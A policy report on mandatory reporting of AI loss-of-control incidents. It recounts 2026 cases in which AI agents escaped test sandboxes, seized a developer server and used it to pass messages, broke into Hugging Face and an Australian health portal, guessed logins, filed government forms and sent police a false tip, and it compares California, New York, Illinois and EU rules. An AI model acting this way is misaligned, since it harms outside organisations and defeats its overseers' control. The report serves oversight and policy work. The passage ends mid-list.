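# Mandatory reporting of AI loss-of-control and self-replication incidents: what to report and how soon

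## What AI incident reporting is

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused harm or behaved in a way that could have caused it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such systems, but the practice is new for AI. In their survey for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted a reporting mandate for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force told developers in October 2026 to immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

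The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response, which are often confused with it. An incident report is a formal notice that a company sends to an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and repairing the damage. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to file many of these reports, which gives them a stake in its arguments for narrow duties.

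In 2026 governments became particularly concerned about AI systems doing things that their developers neither asked for nor allowed. For example, a system may copy itself, resist shutdown, hide what it can do, or take computing power and credentials that nobody gave it.

### Agents, weights and sandboxes

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines the term with its own threshold of computing power or revenue. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of this file and enough computers, including a thief, can run the model without the developer's help.

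An AI model by itself only produces output in response to input. It becomes an AI agent when a developer surrounds it with software that lets it run code, use websites or send messages over many steps toward a goal. This software is called "scaffolding" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

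Developers train and test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems, but the agents are not always isolated. In some of Anthropic's tests, the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. An agent that practises an attack under those conditions is attacking real computers that belong to someone else.

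In another Anthropic test, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, filing 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August. In a case OpenAI disclosed in July, by contrast, the company's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository of AI software, to complete their task, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. The three US agencies now advise developers to expect, when building controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

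All of this happened in testing, before or apart from any use by customers. Much of the writing on AI incidents focuses on other settings. Wei and Heim treat reporting as a tool for the period after a model's release, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) discusses monitoring only for systems already in use. A reporting duty that began only at release would miss both the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in.

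### Loss of control, misuse and security breaches

Suppose a developer discovers its model weights on a foreign server that it does not control. If hackers broke in and took them, the incident is an ordinary security breach, with the AI system as the target. If a person with access ordered an agent to send the file, the incident is misuse, with the agent as the instrument. If the agent sent the file without anyone's instruction, the incident is loss of control, with the AI system as the source.

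Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operator's limits and the operator cannot, or for a time does not, stop or correct it. The definition therefore includes a model that files forms on a government website for months before anybody notices, even if its developer could have stopped it in a minute.

One event can fall under several of these headings. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, its developer has lost control of it and the victim has suffered a cyberattack. An agent that makes unauthorised payments, or moves physical machinery without permission, may not breach any computer system. The US agencies distinguish control incidents by whether the agent was instructed to act. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent carries it out (a "prompt injection"), they regard the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of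 a control incident. The owner of the damaged system may see little difference between instructed and uninstructed actions, and the Mitiga co-founder, writing in TechRadar, calls this exclusion a blind spot.

There are still practical reasons to keep the categories apart. Wei and Heim observe that security measures protect AI systems from outsiders, while safety measures protect outsiders from AI systems, so the remedies differ. A developer can patch a security hole, but unwanted behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove. Publishing details of a security flaw can also help attackers, whereas other developers need to hear about a dangerous behaviour so they can look for it in their own models. NIST, the standards agency, is considering a similar division in its revised guidance on incident response. According to MeriTalk, Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving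 AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That plan groups misuse with loss of control, so the line between those two is less settled than the line separating them from security breaches.

Self-exfiltration and self-replication are also distinct. In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. In self-replication, it sets up another running copy of itself without authorisation. Either can happen without the other, since exfiltrated weights do nothing until someone runs them, and an agent can start an extra instance of itself on its developer's own machines without any file leaving the company. Containment is hardest when both happen, because the developer cannot simply switch off a copy that runs on someone else's hardware. NIST, NSA and CISA cover both when they ask developers to watch for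 ways of copying weights and of performing "unmonitored model inference", which means running a model where nobody is checking what it does.

### What an authority can do with a report

The most immediate use of a report is to warn the people whose systems an agent has touched, who usually have no part in the test. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. In about half, the agent reached an outside party, and none of the organisations affected was training or evaluating an agent at the time. A company that does not know an agent has its password has no reason to change it. Developers can give these warnings themselves, and the US agencies ask them to, but a duty to report means someone other than the developer also knows who is at risk.

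An authority can also coordinate containment. On its own systems, a developer can stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and revoke the credentials they obtained. The agencies recommend all three steps, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Once an agent has reached machines that belong to others, several organisations have to act together quickly. A report covered in ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* called for a British system whose main functions would include coordinating responses to major incidents "where speed is critical", investigating root causes and spotting early signs of larger harms. However, as the Frontier Model Forum cautions, a mechanism for receiving reports does not give an authority the staff or procedures to act on them.

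Patterns across incidents take longer to appear, and each developer sees mainly its own failures. An authority that collects reports from all developers can tell a one-off event from a recurring one. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), adverse-event reporting in other fields pools information that may warn users, inform later regulation or help develop best practice. Hoefer expects a body of reports on agents to show which safeguards catch failures and which events look alarming in a test but rarely lead to harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further and proposes an independent board to investigate significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations.

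Finally, an authority can use reports to enforce the law. A report can lead to an audit or a penalty, and that prospect alone may change how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. That figure is for data breaches, and nobody has a comparable one for AI agents yet.

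### Speed, depth and the two-stage report

These purposes make conflicting demands on an incident report. For warning or containment, a few facts within hours (what the agent did, which systems it reached and whether it is still running) are more useful than a complete account within weeks. To learn from the event, investigators need to reconstruct the agent's actions from logs, find the control that failed and check that a repair would have prevented the incident. Doing this well takes more than a day. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will lead to premature, unreliable reports or impose unrealistic burdens.

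The usual answer is to split the report in two. The company first sends a short initial notice before it knows the cause, then a root-cause analysis that explains why the event happened and what will prevent a repeat. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting of this kind for high-severity AI incidents, since the notice lets officials judge whether they need to respond while the company continues investigating. With the report split this way, the Forum's objection mainly concerns what the first notice should contain and is a much weaker argument against early notice.

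There is still no agreement on how much an initial report should include. In a comparison of existing templates, Sidhu and colleagues find that the European Commission first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, leaving definitive root causes to the final report. CSET and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ask for detailed causal categories from the outset in their frameworks. Sidhu and colleagues attribute such variation to a lack of agreement about what incident reports are for. The Commission's sequence is the sensible choice when an AI agent may still be active.

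A second conflict, between learning and punishment, remains even if the report is split. Other developers need a candid account of what failed, and of when the engineers knew, to avoid the same failure. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same account to establish what the company knew. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems with both goals are rare because the goals call for opposite designs. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, addressed this conflict by handing its best-known voluntary scheme to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes reporters' identities. Wei and Heim doubt that this approach would work for AI, where competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information.

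### Harm triggers and behaviour triggers

Every mandatory reporting system needs a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. Under a harm trigger, an event is reportable only once it has caused a specified harm. The EU's AI Act uses a harm trigger, defining a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Under a behaviour trigger, an event is reportable because of what the AI system did, whether or not harm followed. California's law mostly uses harm triggers, but one clause, which Sidhu and colleagues highlight, can apply without any injury. It covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

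The State Department processed none of the visa applications and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic would therefore have had nothing to report under a rule limited to death, injury or serious damage, but it would have had to report the episode under a rule covering agents that act on outside systems without authorisation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in October 2026 that serious failures and near misses may not trigger existing requirements but can still offer lessons to everyone.

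One advantage of harm triggers is that outsiders can often verify an injury or a power cut without access to a developer's logs. A short list of harms also keeps the number of reports down. The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad reporting duties would bury the serious cases, so it wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or harm categories and would leave most near misses to voluntary channels. But most safety incidents cause no harm, so a harm trigger would miss the lessons they offer. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. The problem is worse for self-replication, because the best time to stop an unauthorised copy is before it has done anything, and a harm trigger doesn't require a report until harm has occurred.

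The weakness of a behaviour trigger is that someone must define precisely which behaviour counts. Agents overstep their instructions in trivial ways as well as serious ones, and companies can exploit a loose definition. Wei and Heim recount that when the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems were safety-related, in one case before recalling vehicles for the same fault.

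Anyone drafting a reporting rule therefore has three decisions to make. The first is which events to cover, and whether to define them by harm or by behaviour. The second is the threshold at which a covered event becomes serious enough to report. Small gaps in the threshold matter. When some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also stolen. The third is the deadline, including when it starts to run. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Anthropic would have met a fifteen-day deadline that ran from detection, but the police would still have learned that the tip was false more than two months after it was sent.

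## The incidents of 2026 and how long notice took

The delay between an incident and a report is the time the developer takes to notice what its agent did, plus the time it then takes to tell the victim or an authority. A deadline that runs from detection shortens only the second part, so its value depends on which part took longer in 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could break into computer systems. Some of the test tasks were impossible to solve as set, and the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They got out of their sandbox, reached the internet on 8 July and tried Hugging Face because it might host the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. OpenAI said in an August technical report that the agents had run code on 41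 server instances, taken production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach's summary of the company's account. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

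When OpenAI learned of the announcement, it did not suspect its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm about a separate attack on the company's own infrastructure by agents in the same series of tests. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm. By then the agents had read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes keys and credentials.

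On 20 July the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account at an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. From the combined evidence, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers, and it told Hugging Face that day. OpenAI made the finding public on 21 July, before it had finished containing the models. On 29 July it was still finding and shutting down another version from the same family.

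OpenAI therefore took nine days to recognise the break-in and then less than a day to tell the victim. OpenAI dates the start of the episode to 8 July, when the agents reached the internet, while the first action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July. Both companies say the agents entered production systems on 11 July.

The nine days look worse given what OpenAI's staff had already seen. Around 26 May an internal team observed an agent using a shared software server as a message board, and noticed internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the hacking tests. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. By 4 July the agents' traffic had brought the server down. The agents had also taken administrator control of it, and investigators discovered the takeover on 5 July. OpenAI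 took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and told JFrog, the maker of the server's software, about the flaw on 6 July. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response. It adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant.

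A harm trigger would not have covered the discovery of 5 July, because an agent that seizes its developer's own server has harmed nobody outside the company. A behaviour trigger could have made the discovery reportable six days before the agents entered Hugging Face. It is doubtful whether a report would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI had the same facts and resumed testing within two days, though an outside authority might have asked why it resumed.

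Hugging Face had also been a target on 26 May, when agents in unrelated research used six exposed access tokens belonging to its users to create a repository there. The agents then set up a relay to the wider internet on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. It described the episode in the August report, three months later.

### The Medicare portal

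Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI model got into a government system in Australia. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model for internal use and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, which was hard to find. According to the company statement reproduced by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, the model then went beyond what OpenAI had authorised and got into the non-public side of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

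The most exact chronology comes from emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets it out day by day. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian Eastern Standard Time. It was still 18 June in the United States, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and most news outlets give that date.

Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because the July Hugging Face attack led the company to review its earlier training and testing, covering billions of runs. OpenAI began that review at least a month after the intrusion, and its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August.

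OpenAI alone was responsible for the next 29 days of delay. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It used the agency's address for public tips about security flaws. Staff check that address once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, and they found the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says they confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, that day. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email was sent. Albanese announced it from New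 York on 23 September (24 September in Australia).

Albanese complained about the delay and called the way OpenAI gave notice unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's choice of inbox is partly defensible, because the agency had set up the address for tips about security flaws and an independent researcher who had spotted this one would have used it. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and staff triage messages to that address as software flaws. The government bears some of the blame for the later delay, because the warning took nine days to move up through its ranks.

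The notice appears to have been wrong about credentials, even after a month of preparation. OpenAI wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its public statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The discrepancy would matter to anyone deciding which passwords to change. Waiting does not appear to have prevented a mistake here, though companies often defend late notices on the ground that early ones may be wrong.

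The same review turned up activity on three other Australian sites, and OpenAI's account of them shows how much such cases vary:

- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool and received system configuration and operational logs along with the data.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
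- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to get past access controls and failed. What they downloaded appears to have been public already.

OpenAI says its models saw no individual records at any of the three. The last case is close to a pure near-miss, and OpenAI would have had no reason to mention it under a rule limited to successful intrusions.

### OpenAI's apology to Australia

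OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises both for the unauthorised access and for how the company handled it afterwards. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. OpenAI is also extending its review of past tests back to November 2025, which may uncover more old incidents.

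Kwon told the hearing that the delay came about because OpenAI had been trying to work out its own standard for voluntary disclosure, and that it should have consulted more people about it. The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the company would support a mandatory disclosure framework because it would make expectations clear. OpenAI had reasons to be agreeable at the hearing, including a large data centre it is helping to build outside Sydney. Still, companies rarely volunteer that they should have spoken before they knew the facts, because regulators can hold them to that later.

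Some evidence suggests the change is real. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited new precautions, including real-time monitoring of models during tests, with alarms for unauthorised internet use. If the 48 hours run from detection, OpenAI cut its reporting time from 29 days to two within a month, without understanding its models any better.

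### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic published the results of a review, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet while working in or with an outside partner's test environment and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the company found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test records, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April, which would mean the earliest intrusion stayed hidden for three to four months. Anthropic has not named the three organisations, so outsiders cannot ask them when they learned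 of the intrusions.

In a follow-up, Anthropic found that during the incidents Claude had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. A developer therefore can't rely on the agent's notes to show that a target was real, and has to check the network traffic or the target itself.

Two further Anthropic cases became public in October, the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both, the agent only filled in a form or sent a message, as any member of the public can, so a security alarm set to catch intrusions would probably not have gone off. The dates of the visa applications support this. Some are from August, after Anthropic had published its July review, which had looked only at cybersecurity tests and so was not suited to finding a model that files paperwork.

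Google's case has the fewest known dates. Its Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during testing in May, and Google confirmed this in September. The news agency AFP, reporting on the Sydney hearing, said the model guessed login credentials. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* counts Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit in 2026 that one of its models had got into real systems, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

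These are the better-documented cases, and there are others. Mitiga's co-founder has compiled a longer list, but Mitiga is a security vendor, so the list is more useful for finding leads to check than for measuring how often such incidents happen.

### Detection against reporting

In the table below, detection means the day the developer knew its own agent had affected somebody outside the company. The Medicare dates are Australian ones. Where a source gives only a month, the gap is a range covering every possible date in that month.

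| Case | Event | Detection by developer | Notice to victim or authority | Public disclosure | Event to detection | Detection to notice | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 9 days | under 1 day | 5 days (Hugging Face), 10 days (OpenAI) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 days | 29 days | 97 days |
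| Anthropic, three organisations | from April | by 30 July | no date | 30 July | up to 3–4 months | no date | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | no date | no date | October | no date | no date | 4–5 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, police tip | July | late September | early October | October | 7–13 weeks | about 2 weeks at most | 2–3 months |
| Google, three companies | May | no date | no date | September | no date | no date | 3–5 months |

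Detection took longer than reporting in all three cases that have both figures. In the Medicare case, detection took up 65 percent of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. If OpenAI had written to Canberra on the day it documented the incident, the warning would still have come nearly eight weeks after the break-in.

Three cases are a small sample, and the developers supplied most of the dates. The sample also probably makes detection look faster than it is, because the table cannot include incidents that nobody has found yet. Victims vary in how well they detect intrusions. Hugging Face, a technology company, caught its intruder within days, while Services Australia never caught its own.

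The 29 days in the Medicare case still matter, though they are the smaller share. Services Australia began repairing its portal only after reading the email, and throughout the month before, anyone else who found the same way in could have used it. OpenAI could have ended that exposure with a short message.

A reporting deadline alone will not make developers detect incidents sooner, but the tools to do so exist. OpenAI already used an automated reviewer to monitor the actions of agents in its products, but had not applied it to its tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records from the Hugging Face attack, it flagged many of the dangerous actions. The result is probably flattering, because the company was checking its own tool against an incident it already understood. Even so, much of the nine-day delay seems to come from OpenAI's choice of what to monitor. A reporting law that covers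 testing will achieve more if developers also have to monitor their tests.

Whether detection was slower than disclosure also depends on what counts as the event. The table starts the Hugging Face case when the agents reached an outsider, but they had already seized OpenAI's own server on 26 June. OpenAI discovered the seizure nine days later, on 5 July, and told JFrog about the software flaw the next day. The public did not learn that OpenAI's agents had escaped its control until 21 July, 16 days after the discovery. If the seizure is the reportable event, disclosure took longer than detection, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during the delay.

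## What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

Each law's definition of a reportable event determines whether OpenAI had to report the seizure of its own server or the attack on Hugging Face that followed. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's begin in 2027. All three use nearly the same definition, and neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare break-in clearly meets it. The EU's AI Act also ties reporting to harm, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code under the Act that sets deadlines for reporting cyberattacks and self-exfiltration as well.

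### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The duty to report applies regardless of revenue, whereas some other duties in the law, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The duty to report also applies whether or not the model has been released. A report must state whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, so the legislature evidently expected reports about unreleased models.

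A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident". There are four kinds (the names are informal):

- Weights clause: unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophe clause: harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss-of-control clause: loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
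- Deception clause: a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user. An agent that leaves its sandbox and breaks into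 a company is doing the second and third, so the 2026 incidents meet the conduct requirement but not the harm threshold.

The natural reading of the catastrophe clause is that a catastrophic risk has materialised only when the deaths, injuries or losses reach the stated size. A regulator might argue that any harm counts once the dangerous event is under way, but a developer deciding whether to file is unlikely to choose that reading.

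The weights clause covers both theft by outsiders and self-exfiltration, but it applies only when death or bodily injury results, which removes most of its value as a warning. If a model copied its weights to a server abroad, its developer would have nothing to report under this clause until someone was hurt. The list does not include self-replication on the developer's own machines or resisting shutdown, though either could fall under the loss-of-control clause once it had injured someone. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a developer would also have to decide whether a model was out of control if the developer could have stopped it but wasn't watching.

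Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is hurt. It requires the model to deceive its developer, so the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would not qualify on its own, because it misled an outsider. The deception must also serve to subvert controls or monitoring, which excludes a model that lies to its developer about whether it finished a task.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. Developers build such tests to find out whether a model will deceive its overseers when it has the opportunity. OpenAI designed the tests in the Hugging Face case to measure hacking ability, so the exception would not have released the company from reporting if an agent had deceived OpenAI's monitors during them.

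The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to apply, because SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring an increase. A model that disables its own logging so that it can go on attacking real companies probably meets the condition, while one that hides a small breach of its network rules probably does not. The developer makes this judgement alone, before any official has seen the facts, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

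Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so an escaped model does not always trigger it. For example, if an agent has taken over hospital equipment but has not yet harmed a patient, the developer has no 24-hour deadline under SB 53 unless the deception clause makes the event a critical safety incident.

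Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, so Hugging Face could have reported OpenAI's agents itself. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. Large developers also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state might learn of an event such as the server seizure from these summaries, if the developer thought it relevant to the assessment.

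Outsiders have no easy way to find out whether a developer has filed an incident report in California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce summaries of the reports, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so they will not show which company filed. Officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the state unless OpenAI or one of these recipients publishes the report.

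### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature repealed its first version of the RAISE Act and replaced it with a text much closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Summaries written before the signing may contain definitions that are no longer in the law. The four clauses in the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's word for word, including the exception for evaluations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats them too.

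The three laws differ mainly in who receives the report and how soon:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports, on the likeliest reading |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
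| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it did | The developer learns enough for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
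| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Incident reporting in Illinois will probably become mandatory before 2028. The act's section on incident reports has no date of its own, and Illinois acts without a stated date normally take effect on the following 1 January, so a developer that waited until 2028 would be taking a considerable risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists incident reporting in a sentence that opens with "beginning January 1, 2028", but in the act itself that date applies to the safety framework and the yearly audit.

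The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois makes it harder to delay a report by continuing to investigate. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the attackers at Hugging Face. If the attack had been a critical safety incident, that conclusion would have been enough to start a 72-hour deadline. In California, OpenAI could have argued that it was still confirming the facts and so had not yet discovered an incident. That argument would be weak after such a conclusion, but the word "discovering" supports it better than "reasonable belief" does.

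New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Many models will meet that condition, though a developer might dispute it for a research model kept on servers elsewhere. In New York and Illinois, only large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, face penalties for failing to report, though smaller frontier developers have the same duty.

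All three state laws let the state designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer that follows it counts as complying. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. A national reporting duty could therefore let developers file one report instead of several, but only if the federal definition were at least as strict as the states' definitions.

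### The Hugging Face and Medicare cases under the state laws

The Hugging Face attack is not covered by the weights clause because OpenAI's account includes no theft of a frontier model's weights and nobody was injured. It is not covered by the catastrophe clause because the agents took credentials and private code, with no sign of losses near $1 billion. The loss-of-control clause does not apply either, because no death or bodily injury resulted, although OpenAI clearly lost control for days of agents that were attacking another company.

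The remaining question is whether the deception clause applies. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a server that fetched software packages for them, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. They also seized a server and left messages for one another on it. Breaking a control is different from deceiving the person who set it. A regulator could argue that the agents disguised their communications by passing them through a server meant for software. OpenAI could answer that one of its monitoring tools had flagged suspicious activity in June, and that misusing a server is disobedient but not deceptive. On the published facts, OpenAI has the stronger argument, though evidence that agents had hidden their activity from its monitors would change that.

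A regulator would have a stronger case under the condition about catastrophic risk, because the definition includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, and several hundred agents carried one out. OpenAI would reply that the agents were looking for answers to a test, but that motive does not make the same skills less dangerous if used against a power company.

If the deception clause did apply, the reporting period would have started on 5 July, when OpenAI discovered that agents had seized its server. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off its attackers. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet again and three days before they entered Hugging Face's production systems. However, New York's law was not yet in force, and a report might not have changed anything.

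The Medicare case is easier to classify. Nobody was hurt, the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and in its account OpenAI mentions neither a theft of weights nor being deceived by the model. The incident therefore meets none of the four clauses, and OpenAI broke no SB 53 deadline by taking 29 days to write to Services Australia.

A report to California would not have helped Australia much, because none of the three laws requires a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent entered. California may pass a report on to the federal government, which might then tell the victim. Separate data breach laws may require the developer to warn the victim directly, depending on what the agent took and where.

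### The AI Act's duty to report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

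Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident. As DLA Piper (2025) set it out, an incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- someone's death, or serious damage to someone's health
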